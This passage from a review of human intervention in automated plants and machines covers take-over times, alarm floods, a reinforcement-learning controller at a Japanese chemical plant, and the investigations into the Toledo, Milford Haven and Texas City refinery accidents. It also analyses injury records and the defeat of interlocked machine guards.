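Researchers have measured take-over times far more often in cars than in factories. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. A meta-analysis they cite found that study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

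Take-over times in real cars can differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. The average may be this short partly because test drivers were already watching the road.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 276 seconds that people without AI advice took to act on the pressure fault, which is about 100 times the average for drivers. Drivers are timed from the request, while people in the formaldehyde plant are timed from the fault, before any alarm has sounded. Even with the same starting point, the two figures would measure different achievements. Liang and colleagues count a take-over as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The closest equivalent in the formaldehyde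 plant is switching a valve to manual, and how soon people switched did not predict whether they succeeded.

A plant operator has to infer a hidden cause from its effects and then wait to find out whether the remedy works, whereas a driver can usually see the hazard and the car responds to the wheel at once. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, built a computer model of an operator going through these steps. The simulated operator identifies the alarm, examines how the reading has changed over time and recalls what worked before. It then moves a valve slightly, waits for the effect and starts again if the process has not recovered. The model's eye movements were similar to those of ten people who completed 110 tasks. In the simulator, the operator had two minutes to correct a disturbance before the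 plant shut down automatically. That is little time for repeated attempts at diagnosis, but far longer than the 5 to 15 seconds commonly recommended for take-overs in cars.

Drivers also respond more slowly in more complex situations. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The added delay is small because the driver still has only a few options, such as braking or changing lanes.

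Some of the driving research is useful to factories, although the specific times it reports don't carry over. Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a time budget based on the average leaves many people too little time. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long a person will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a take-over time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers therefore used less than a third of the available time, compared with the half that Bridges and colleagues allow plant operators. Liang and colleagues also note that a request can come too early, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

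## What records and interviews from working plants show

Control systems in process plants log every alarm automatically, so there is fair evidence on how often working plants call an operator. Evidence on what the operator does next is much weaker, because a log may record that somebody moved a valve but not why, or whether it was the right one. For robots and learned controllers, most of the published figures come from the companies that make or use them.

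### Alarm rates since the 1990s

In the 1990s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) presented early findings at a colloquium in London, in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, and the HSE published their full report in 1998. They found significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. They went to four refineries, five chemical plants, a pharmaceutical plant, a gas terminal and three power stations, according to *Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), a summary of the colloquium from inside BP. At some of these plants, alarms averaged more than one every two minutes. Many were repeats or came from equipment that was out of service, and operators sometimes accepted them "blindly". The survey estimated that incidents which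 better alarm systems might have prevented cost up to £1 million per site per year.

Engineers from the Sizewell B nuclear power station told the colloquium that its operators received about 730 alarms a day, down from about 6,500 before automatic filtering. In March 1997, half of the alarms came from 70 of the station's roughly 11,000 alarm points. The number of alarms varied with the time of day and the day of the week, which suggested that routine maintenance by the operators' colleagues was a common cause. Repairing or reclassifying a few dozen alarm points could have removed much of the load, but the operators were used to it and resisted having fewer alarms.

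Logs from a few years later look better. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) analysed 90 monthly data sets from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. Each console normally had one operator. Under EEMUA's guide, an average of less than one alarm in 10 minutes in steady operation is very likely acceptable, one to two is manageable, and more than five is probably too demanding. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm in 10 minutes, and roughly another quarter were in the manageable range.

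| Records | Average alarms in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| HSE survey of British plants, 1990s | About 5 |
| Sizewell B, 1997 | About 5 |
| 37 consoles, early 2000s | 2.3 (median 1.8) |

The apparent improvement is uncertain. The companies in the later study supplied more data from their better consoles, where the figures were easier to obtain, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse than these figures. On the other hand, the averages include periods of upset, so they are higher than the rate in steady operation.

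The newest large set of logs comes from ships. The Maritime Executive's *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026) reports that Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, collected alarm data from 11 vessels over 2,000 days of operation. Fewer than half the vessels met the target of at most 30 alarms an hour. That target is lenient, since it equals the rate of five every 10 minutes that the HSE survey found in the 1990s. One cruise ship reached about 2,600 alarms a day, or 18 every 10 minutes, well above the usual threshold for an alarm flood.

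On ships whose engine rooms run unattended, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*. Marine engineers live on board, so this figure is more relevant to a plant that runs a line unattended overnight and phones a technician at home when something goes wrong. It does not carry over to a factory with three shifts.

Average alarm rates are also a poor guide to the busiest periods, which matter most. The ASM Consortium's allowance of a minute per alarm is based on videos of simulator training, in which operators took about 49 seconds per alarm. At that speed, 2.3 alarms in 10 minutes would take up a comfortable 19% of an operator's time. But 24 of the 37 consoles had at least one 10-minute period with more than 100 alarms, which would take over 80 minutes to handle. Only two consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in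 10 minutes, and Reising and Montgomery could not tell whether those two were better designed or had not had a serious upset.

### How operators cope with too many alarms

The HSE report opens with a story about an operator called Reg, whose reactor shuts down. Bransby and Jenkinson invented the plant and the people, but they based Reg's use of the alarm system on reported events and on observations of operators during a plant shutdown. In the story, alarms arrive at more than 30 a minute. Reg keeps silencing the horn and works from the plant displays, and he is too busy to look at the alarm list for 20 minutes. When he finally pages through it, he misses an important alarm in the middle of the fifth page. His behaviour is sensible because nobody could read the list in time, but it removes whatever protection the list was supposed to give.

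Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, describes operators who cope more crudely, by pressing "acknowledge all" or putting a sock in the alarm horn. Nearly all the organisations he asked said they had high alarm rates, and nearly all said they did not train operators for a flood of alarms. On one Mediterranean gas platform, 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, so operators could not tell from the ranking which to answer first. Foord is drawing on his experience as a consultant rather than a survey, and consultants tend to see plants that have problems. However, British safety inspectors report similar difficulties. In a presentation summary published by EEMUA, they say inspections often find operators who misunderstand what an alarm means or are unsure what to do about it.

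Some plants use software to help operators cope with repeating alarms. At the Drax power station in the 1990s, if an alarm sounded 10 times in five minutes, the system shelved it, or temporarily silenced it, for 20 minutes. If the alarm was still repeating after that, the system shelved it for twice as long, and kept doubling the time up to 640 minutes. The alarm list showed shelved alarms in a different colour, but an operator who overlooked the colour could go more than 10 hours without another warning.

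To help reduce the number of alarms, the HSE survey included a questionnaire asking operators how useful each one was. Operators sort each alarm into one of five categories: required action, required a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. EEMUA's guide adopted the questionnaire and set a target score. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) tested the questionnaire on qualified operators from a British plant, each with at least three years' experience. In a realistic simulator, 13 of them faced the same 28 alarms in the same order. Agreement between their ratings was 0.175, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. A second scenario, with six usable questionnaires, gave 0.196.

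One of the 28 alarms illustrates how much the operators disagreed. Five classed it as requiring action, three as requiring a check, four as worth noting and one as a nuisance. Vague categories may explain some of this, since the form came with no guidance. But experienced operators may also differ in what they do with the same alarm. If so, a company that deletes the alarms most operators find useless will sometimes delete one that a colleague depends on.

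### What counts as an intervention on a robot

Published intervention rates for factory robots are hard to find, partly because of how interventions are defined. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's humanoid robots at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots. They picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture to within five millimetres. Figure AI tracked interventions, which it defines as times when a human had to pause or reset a robot. It set a goal of zero per shift but has not published the result.

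Its other figures do not provide the missing information. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. At the required rate of three parts per 84-second cycle, a robot would have loaded about 160,000 in that time. The robots may have waited for other machines, worked more slowly or stood still until somebody came to help, but the totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

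The company also aimed for more than 99% of cycles per shift to end with all three parts in the right place. A 10-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so a robot could misplace parts in four of them and still meet this target. Somebody would then have to correct the parts, but if a worker did so without pausing or resetting the robot, the shift would still count as having no interventions.

The definition matters even more when people help remotely. Suppose a warehouse picking robot cannot detect where one parcel ends and the next begins, so it requests help and a remote worker clicks on the right outline. Nobody has paused or reset anything. A supplier that counts requests could therefore publish a very different rate from one that counts resets, even if their robots are identical.

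*QU4LITY*, from the European manufacturing research association EFFRA, describes a factory pilot at the manufacturer RiaStone that is designed to call the operator rarely. Quality-control systems run by themselves and need the operator only as an "operational tie-breaker", who analyses the incident and enters a solution on a screen. *QU4LITY* gives no figure for how often this happens.

### A learned controller in a chemical plant

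One learned controller has a public record of several years. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, uses it at its Yokkaichi plant on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's account of a talk by an ENEOS manager, describes how the company handed this work to an AI from Yokogawa, a maker of control systems.

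The AI first learned by trial and error on a simulator of the column. Operators then reviewed its suggestions for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, ENEOS let the AI move the valves, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active. Operators could turn it off at any time.

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. After about a year, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had eliminated the need for manual inputs and used 40% less steam than manual control. According to the ENEOS manager, the AI has now been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

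That is an impressive record, but all of it comes from the supplier or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. It is also weaker evidence about overrides than it seems. If takeovers happen at random, 35 days without one are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 12 days. The companies have published no count of overrides for the later years, and "no model-related problems" could exclude cases where an operator switched the AI off because of a faulty sensor.

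No operator took over from the AI during the 35 days, but some considered stopping it. In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The run continued, so either someone reassured them or they changed their minds. They had the means to stop the AI but apparently did not feel free to use it without asking. In hindsight the AI was right to continue, and stopping it at the first surprise would have ended a successful trial. Phoning first would be a poor safeguard, though, on a process that leaves only a few minutes to act.

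Plant staff describe the fallback as going back to normal operation, which for these two valves meant manual control, because nothing else had worked. An operator who takes over today would be doing a job the AI has done for four years. The staff say they learn new techniques by watching it, but the published accounts do not mention any regular hands-on practice of the kind Bainbridge recommends.

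### What operators say about workload, skill and stopping

The EU's agency for safety and health at work, EU-OSHA, has collected interviews from several workplaces with AI or advanced robots. Its *Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing (ID3)* covers a German factory that makes circuit breakers and other switching equipment. An automatic test there checks soldered joints that are hard to see and flags suspected faults. An inspector used to examine every flag, and many were false. An AI now uses X-ray images and past data to estimate which flags are false, and the inspector receives only the rest.

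Inspectors reportedly spend less time at the screen, take more frequent breaks, make fewer errors and have time for other tasks. This is one of the few accounts of an AI that reduces the number of calls instead of adding to them. But if the AI wrongly dismisses a real fault, nobody tests the part by hand and the inspector never learns of the mistake, so interviews with inspectors cannot reveal it. Elsewhere in the factory, some workers find the constant retraining a strain, particularly older ones and those less comfortable with technology.

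EU-OSHA expects the inspectors to keep their skill because they still perform the same task, only less often, but says newcomers could find the skill harder to acquire. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who never did the work manually. In this case it remains a prediction because the system was new when the interviews took place.

Operators at the factory can give feedback on a new system and veto it during its safety check, and every system has an emergency stop. Once a system is running, operators must use it, and only a specialist may adjust it. Operators can therefore stop a machine that looks dangerous, but they usually cannot correct one that makes mistakes. If the AI sends too many good parts for inspection, for example, the inspector can file a suggestion but has to keep inspecting them.

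The evidence on pressure to keep production running is mostly indirect. As Foord points out, an alarm ahead of an automatic shutdown is there to save production. An operator who lets the plant shut down has kept it safe but lost the production that the alarm was meant to save. In the story about Reg, a wider shutdown would cost £20,000 an hour and the boss is always talking about "avoidable losses", but these details come from the invented part of the story. The phone calls at Yokkaichi may show that operators hesitate to interrupt a run their managers care about, but ordinary caution about an unfamiliar machine would explain them just as well.

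Interviews are weak evidence on this question. EU-OSHA held at most five per workplace, and interviewed managers and technical staff as well as operators. The Yokkaichi staff were quoted in a supplier's publicity material, where one of them rated the AI's reliability at 100%. An operator who felt unable to stop a line would be unlikely to say so in either setting.

### Why the record is thin

Plants have far more data than they use. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator (formerly the PSA), audited control rooms at 54 offshore facilities and land plants in 2021, after earlier inspections had found high alarm rates and many alarms that stayed active for long periods. The PSA's *Responsibility, expertise and maintenance with control room alarm management systems* explains that the 54 included most such sites in the country, so the audit wasn't limited to the better ones. Embergsrud's *Erfaringer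 fra sektorvidt tilsyn med styring av alarmhåndtering og menneskelige faktorer* (2023) reports that the agency asked each site for a year and a half of data.

PSA's *Gassco Karsto alarm management system in control room* lists no breaches at the Kårstø gas plant but calls for improvement in how the company collects, processes and uses its data. Later audits covered drillers' cabins, the small control rooms from which crews run the drilling. Havtil's *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins* found that tools for analysing alarms were inadequate and that companies rarely used the information they gathered to improve working conditions. According to Havtil's *Archer drilling cabin alarm management systems*, the contractor Archer had set no internal requirements for alarm management in the cabins it ran on 13 facilities, and the regulator ordered it to correct this by September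 2025.

Amazu and colleagues note that so many different faults can cause an alarm that plants typically do not automate the recovery. A company that wants to study its operators' responses therefore has no standard sequence of actions to compare with the log. If an operator opens a valve two minutes after an alarm, that could be the remedy, a routine adjustment or a mistake. Reising and Montgomery met a simpler version of this problem when the companies in their study said that separating upsets from normal operation in the logs would take too much work.

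Successful interventions are the hardest to find. When an operator slows a noisy pump in time, the log shows a changed pump speed but no alarm. The wet sponge in the yoghurt plant would have left no trace except a shift with fewer stops. The operators' calls at Yokkaichi are public only because someone happened to mention them in an interview. Failures are more likely to be investigated, so a count based on investigated cases makes operators look worse than they are. Company publicity makes the machines look better than they are, because a supplier is more likely to publish a count when it is zero.

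A better log would need only one line per call, recording the trigger, when the operator first acted, what the operator did and whether the process recovered. If each line took half a minute to write, an operator with two alarms in 10 minutes could easily keep up. In a flood of 100 alarms, writing the lines would take 50 minutes, so somebody would have to reconstruct the most informative entries afterwards from the control system's log and the operator's memory.

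## Accident investigations and injury records

Accident investigators compare the alarm log with radio recordings, valve positions and interviews, so they can often find out why an operator acted as they did. But they mostly do this only when a call has ended badly. The operator may respond wrongly or too late, so that the process gets out of control, or the machine may injure the person who came to fix it even though the process is under control. The best evidence on loss of control comes from refineries, and the best evidence on injuries comes from factory injury records.

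### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, one an operator and the other a trainee. The CSB put the damage at about $597 million, including loss of use.

The fuel was naphtha, a light, flammable liquid that the refinery separates from crude oil in the crude tower. The naphtha collects in an overhead drum. Some of it normally goes to a gas plant, where it removes sulphur from gas in a second tower. The cleaned gas flows to a fuel drum, which supplies furnaces and boilers and should contain almost no liquid.

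The trouble began the previous evening with a level gauge on the overhead drum. The refinery had recently replaced the gauge, and water now spilled into the naphtha line at a reading of 69% instead of 100%, but nobody had told the operators. The water upset equipment downstream, and by morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. At 7:48 a.m. operators working outside asked to bypass that section. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started at 7:54 and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small pipe broke off. Operators sprayed the escaping naphtha with water, and it did not ignite.

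They then shut down the leaking unit and bypassed the gas plant, but the bypass left an open route from the gas-plant tower to the fuel drum. The crude tower kept running, with only a storage tank to take its naphtha. Its pressure exceeded the setting of the lowest relief valve 11 times during the day shift.

Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the crude tower down or stopping its feed, and decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it. The night shift arrived without knowing about these options, or that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas-plant tower. One of the two operators in the control room had worked there alone for less than a month. The other, with six years' experience, had come in to help.

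One of them cut off the supply of light crude oil to reduce the amount of naphtha. The sudden change upset the crude tower and produced a surge of naphtha instead.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:56 | Operator starts cutting the light crude |
| 5:39 | Overhead drum alarms sound |
| 5:41 | Operator opens the valve from the overhead drum to the gas plant |
| 5:53 | High-level alarms sound for the gas-plant tower |
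| 6:06 | Operator shelves those alarms |
| 6:09 | Naphtha starts to spill into the fuel drum |
| 6:10 | Fuel drum alarms sound |
| 6:16 | Control room radios the outside operators to check the drum |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches the first furnace |
| 6:27 | Coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:32 | The brothers start draining naphtha onto the ground |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
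| 7:04 | Operator finds the source and closes the valve |

The decision at 5:41 made sense given what the operators knew. The level in the overhead drum had risen from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes, and an overflow could have shut down a compressor and, with it, another unit. One operator saw that a drum beyond the gas-plant tower was only 36% full and suggested storing the naphtha there. But the closed outlet blocked flow to that drum, so the tower filled instead.

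### Enough time, but no diagnosis

The alarms at 5:53 were the best chance to prevent the fire. They sounded 16 minutes before naphtha spilled into the fuel drum and 27 minutes before it reached a furnace, and the remedy was to close one valve from the control room. Bridges and colleagues proposed a quick check for whether analysts can count an operator's response as a safeguard. It requires at least 15 minutes, so this response would have met the time requirement.

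The alarm would have failed a test of independence because it relied on the operators to recognise their own action as the mistake. They had sent naphtha to the tower on purpose, and may have shelved the alarm because they expected the level there to rise.

The next alarm, on the fuel drum, came only ten minutes before naphtha reached a furnace. The control room took about six of those minutes to call the outside operators. From 6:10 through 6:17, the control desk received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds.

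The control room received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident. Operators took 49 seconds per alarm in simulator training, so at that rate one person would have needed about 50 hours to deal with them. The CSB concludes that the number of alarms delayed the response and led to errors, and the radio call supports this conclusion. One operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms came in.

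The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel drum, a clue the operators needed to find the source of the liquid. At one stage it sounded 22 times in a minute, but the investigators found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it.

According to the CSB, deadbands and delays, which suppress repeated alarms, would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. This is optimistic, because the 765 alarms in those 75 minutes came from 203 different alarm points. If each had sounded only once, the operators would still have received an average of 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the usual threshold for a flood. Suppressing repeats would have helped, but the operators also needed a way to see where the naphtha was going.

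### A second call, from the control room to the drum

The brothers drained naphtha onto the ground in response to a second request, which came by radio from the control room. An outside operator had reported that the liquid was above the top of the drum's sight glass, a window for checking the level, and was told to "drain it as fast as you guys can". The alarm flood also does not explain the draining, since the brothers were outside and not working through the alarm list.

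Draining vessels was a routine task, but the closed drain to the flare system could carry only about 9,800 barrels a day, and more than 18,700 were flowing towards the drum. Operators also opened a drain to the sewer, but naphtha continued to overflow into the furnaces. At 6:32 the brothers opened two small valves to the ground. Shortly before 6:39 they removed a bolted cover from a larger valve meant for maintenance and released naphtha through it too.

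The two men may have thought the liquid was a water-based solution of amines, chemicals that the refinery uses to clean gas. Other staff believed this, and operators had usually found that solution in the drum. A supervisor had told the two men to keep breathing apparatus nearby because the solution can release toxic hydrogen sulphide, so they were prepared for poisoning but not for a fire. Because both men died, investigators could only infer what the men believed from what their colleagues said and did.

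The drum's instruments could have identified the liquid. One gauge used radar and showed that the liquid had reached the top of the measured range. The other inferred the level from the weight of the liquid, assuming a density close to that of water. Naphtha is lighter, so the second gauge stopped rising too early:

reading when full = density of naphtha / assumed density = 0.67 / 0.998 ≈ 67%

A persistent difference between the gauges meant that the liquid was probably not the amine solution. To realize this, an operator would have had to know what the difference meant and notice it during an alarm flood. Opening a valve at the second gauge then made that gauge's reading fall to zero, which gave the false impression that the drum was emptying.

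A nearby gas detector passed its alarm limit at 6:30, 16 minutes before the fire. Its horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The display still showed the reading, but someone would have had to look for it.

### Missing safeguards and an earlier near miss

The refinery's automatic safeguards acted too late. Relief valves protected the gas-plant tower against high pressure but did not stop liquid from leaving through the bypass. The furnaces' automatic protection could respond only after liquid had entered the fuel pipes. Nothing automatically closed the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. Designers had considered an automatic closure but dropped it in September 2016, before the gas plant was built.

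In November 2019 the refinery had a very similar emergency. A loss of steam left it without an adequate pump to empty the overhead drum. An operator opened the same valve to the gas plant, and naphtha overflowed through the same bypass into the fuel drum. That time, operators closed the valve before any naphtha reached the furnaces and drained the drum to the flare system and the sewer.

The refinery used the "Five Whys" method, in which investigators repeatedly ask why each event happened until they reach a root cause. They traced the incident to a blockage caused by low temperatures elsewhere in the gas plant, and the resulting actions dealt only with that blockage. The initial report had noted that one of the fuel drum's gauges was stuck at about 65%, but nobody turned this into a rule for identifying naphtha. When a team reviewed the gas plant's hazards in 2020, it left the incident out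 because the fuel drum belonged to a different unit's review.

The 2019 near miss is valuable evidence because successful interventions rarely become public. Different circumstances led an operator to make the same choice as in 2022, which makes it harder to dismiss the 2022 decision as unusual carelessness. The outcomes differed partly because operators found the source sooner in 2019. The tower's bottom outlet was also open then, which gave them more time, although the tower still overflowed. Two cases are too few to estimate how often operators would succeed, but they show that the refinery was relying on operators to step in and prevent an accident.

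The overflow needed only an open bypass and too much naphtha, and it had already happened once in the plant's first four years. The fire was therefore less of a rare coincidence than Steve Owens, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, made it sound when he said that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024).

### The decision not to shut down

Operators at Toledo had written authority to stop unsafe work, and some said they had used it before, but nobody used it for the crude tower in time. One control-room operator saw the evening's trouble as a "normal upset" and thought they could handle it. The CSB regards stop-work authority as a last resort because it requires someone to recognise the danger and contradict a group under stress.

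In 2007, an independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries reported that hourly workers at Toledo widely believed production mattered more than process safety. BP told investigators that it knew of no assessment of safety culture at the refinery since then. That finding cannot explain a decision made in 2022, and the refinery may have changed. Still, the refinery had no written limit at which the crude tower had to be shut down, so anyone who wanted to shut it down had to argue for it.

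After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure with such limits. According to the CSB, it would have required operators to stop the tower's feed or shut the tower down before noon, which would have prevented the fatal accident. This argument relies partly on hindsight, because the people who wrote the limits knew how the day had ended. By 4:30 p.m. the tower had begun to stabilise, so continuing may have looked reasonable. But even without hindsight, eight overpressures before the afternoon meeting were abnormal, and the night shift needed to hear what the meeting had discussed.

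Hindsight also affects how investigators describe the cause. The CSB says the cause was operators opening valves and removing the cover, and it lists the missing safeguards, the failure to shut down and the alarm flood as contributing factors. This puts the victims' last action first. The CSB's recommendations are more useful for prevention because they concern equipment, procedures, alarms and industry guidance. Who should bear the blame is a separate legal question.

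### What the refinery changed

The new owner, Ohio Refining Company, made several changes to the equipment:

- The fuel drum now drains to the flare system automatically.
- A metal plate blocks the drain to the sewer during normal operation.
- An alarm sounds when the drum's two gauges differ by more than 10%, a strong sign that the liquid is naphtha or something similar.
- The naphtha valve to the gas plant can open only 41%, which limits the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day.

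The last change is probably the most valuable, because it works even if nobody understands what is happening. The new flow limit is close to the 9,800 barrels a day that the old drain to the flare could carry. The gauge alarm still needs an operator to respond, but it also indicates what is wrong.

The refinery also issued a new alarm policy in June 2023. At first it judged alarm floods by the share of each month they took up, a measure that can hide a very bad day. The control desk was in flood for 0.69% of ten-minute periods on the day before the fire, within the usual 1% target, and for 69% on the day of the fire. In June 2024 the CSB recommended that the refinery examine individual floods and reduce their length and peak rate.

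In response, the company began measuring alarm floods daily as well as monthly. It now logs each time a desk exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and a team reviews every entry and decides what to fix. The company also reviewed the alarms on the desk that controls the crude tower. The CSB accepted these actions and closed the recommendation in December 2024. The CSB reports that alarm performance improved significantly but gives no figures. Only another major upset will show whether the changes work, since the old system also performed well on most days.

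### Milford Haven and Texas City

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the regulator HSE, describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave operators no proper overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

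The third case in the table is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. A tower had overfilled during start-up.

| Problem | Milford Haven, 1994 | Texas City, 2005 | Toledo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading reading | Shut valve shown as open | Level gauge set for the wrong density | Level gauge set for the wrong density |
| Display | No process overview | No adequate view of flows in and out | No adequate view of flows in and out |
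| Alarms | Too many | High-level alarm stayed on throughout the start-up | 3,712 in 12 hours |

The similarities suggest that operators need a display that helps them find the cause. If a screen shows that more liquid is entering a tower than leaving it, the operator can see the problem without reading hundreds of alarms. The CSB recommended such a display after Texas City, and operators at Toledo still did not have one in 2022.

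These cases do not show how dangerous each problem is, because investigators visit plants where something has exploded and look for faults they know from earlier accidents. Plants with the same faults but no explosion get much less attention. For instance, alarm floods occurred at most of the control desks that Reising and Montgomery studied. If most floods end without an accident, a flood is a poor predictor of disaster, although it is still a serious warning.

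### When a stopped machine starts again

Both dangers were present at Toledo, where the people who answered the request also died. In a factory, a machine can injure the person who answers even if the fault is trivial and the process is in no danger.

Injuries of this kind often start with a machine that looks switched off but is waiting for a signal. Suppose a fallen tray blocks a sensor on a packaging line, and the program is set to continue when the sensor is clear. A worker reaches in and removes the tray, and the next arm moves while the worker's hand is still in its path. This can happen even when the worker fixes the fault correctly and the machine follows its program. To prevent the injury, someone has to cut off or block the energy that moves the arm before anyone reaches in, a duty that safety law covers in detail.

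Swedish researchers studied such cases as "automation accidents". *Accident risk and safety protection in automated production* (Backström, 1996) defines these as accidents in which the energy that injures someone was, or should have been, controlled by automated equipment. The definition covers a worker hit by a robot arm, but not one who trips over a cable beside the robot. It includes accidents in which the machine worked as designed as well as those in which it failed.

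The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Moving parts of machines* lists cleaning, adjusting, resetting and repairing among the tasks that bring people into the path of a machine. It notes that the risk of unexpected movements rises when a person no longer directly controls the process, and that most operators of linked machines have experienced them. A Swedish study of 177 automation accidents identified the "unexpected start" as a cause of injury. These starts are harder to predict when machines are linked, because a signal from one machine can set another moving.

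In the Swedish work, Backström took the frequency, context and type of injuries from reports that employers had to file by law, then used special investigations to reconstruct the sequence of events. Such reports can cover a whole country but usually contain little detail, which investigations supply for a small number of cases. *The technical genesis of machine failures leading to occupational accidents* (Backström and Döös, 1997) traces how the machine failures behind 76 automation accidents arose. This investigation can help an engineer find the point at which a technical fault became a danger to someone, but it cannot show how often the same fault harmed nobody.

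Some company databases include incidents without injuries. *Equipment failures and their contribution to industrial incidents and accidents* (2016) used a pulp and paper company's records to examine the number, type and severity of equipment failures in accidents and lesser incidents. Such data can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone, if workers report near misses. The study's results depend on one company's machines and reporting habits.

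The Swedish studies date from the 1990s, so their accident rates would be a poor guide to a modern factory. But the basic hazard remains, since a program can still start a movement that the person beside the machine does not expect.

### Injuries per intervention

A count of injuries says little about the risk of answering a call unless the number of calls is also known. The fault rates that Müller and Oehm cite for packaging show how much this matters. A dairy machine that stops every 4.5 minutes needs about 107 interventions in an eight-hour shift. A bottling machine that stops every 748 minutes needs about two in three shifts. Suppose both run for 750 shifts a year, and each intervention has a one in a million chance of causing an injury:

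| Machine | Interventions a year | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 80,000 | 0.08 |
| Bottling | 480 | 0.0005 |

The dairy machine would injure about 166 times as many people, although interventions on the two machines are equally safe. An inspector who saw only the injury records might order a better guard for the dairy machine, even though reducing the number of faults would help just as much. The inspector could also overlook a danger on the bottling machine, because even if interventions on it were 50 times as dangerous, as they might be if workers seldom practised them, it would still cause fewer injuries than the dairy machine.

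Researchers can partly correct for this with relative frequencies, such as accidents per machine or per worker. Backström and Döös followed 21 plants for two years and reported both absolute and relative figures for types of equipment and occupations (*Absolute and relative frequencies of automation accidents at different kinds of equipment*, 1997). Relative figures are much better than a bare count, but two workers with the same job title can answer very different numbers of calls, so injuries per intervention would be the most useful figure. Modern machines already log their stops, and a company could combine these logs with its injury records. It would also have to record when someone entered the machine, because some stops need only a button press.

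### Why workers defeat safeguards

Many automated machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers sometimes defeat the switch, for instance by fixing it in the closed position, so that they can reach in while the machine runs. Frequent faults give them a strong reason to do so. If opening the guard and restarting adds 30 seconds to each intervention, the total is almost 54 minutes a shift on the dairy machine but only about 20 seconds on the bottling machine. A worker who defeats the guard on the dairy machine saves time at every fault and may never be injured. Warnings alone are unlikely to outweigh that, so a company should also reduce the faults or make the safe method faster.

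Safeguards can also stop working without any decision by the person they protect. A search for workers who break rules would have missed two such failures, at Toledo and Texas City. At Toledo, the gas alarm was missing from the control room because of a configuration error that the operators had no reason to suspect. At Texas City, somebody had chained open a drain valve that led to a sewer. This followed a 1998 hazard review's recommendation, which aimed to prevent liquid from building up in a drum. According to the CSB, nobody assessed what else the change might do. In 2005, flammable liquid flowed through that valve into the sewer.

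Accident records are a weak basis for estimating how dangerous a defeated guard is. Workers have an obvious motive to hide that they bypassed one, and a colleague may restore it before an investigator arrives. Even accurate records need a comparison with machines that hurt nobody. Suppose 25% of accidents happen on machines with defeated guards. If 10% of all machines have defeated guards, the risk on those machines is three times as high:

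relative risk = (25% / 10%) / (75% / 90%) = 3

If 25% of all machines have defeated guards, the same accident records give a relative risk of 1, as though the guards made no difference. This figure could be misleading, because workers may defeat guards mostly on machines that are less dangerous to begin with, or take more care once a guard is defeated. An inspector would need to check a random sample of machines, including those without accidents, and record how often people reach into each one.

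## What safety law requires of machines that call for a person

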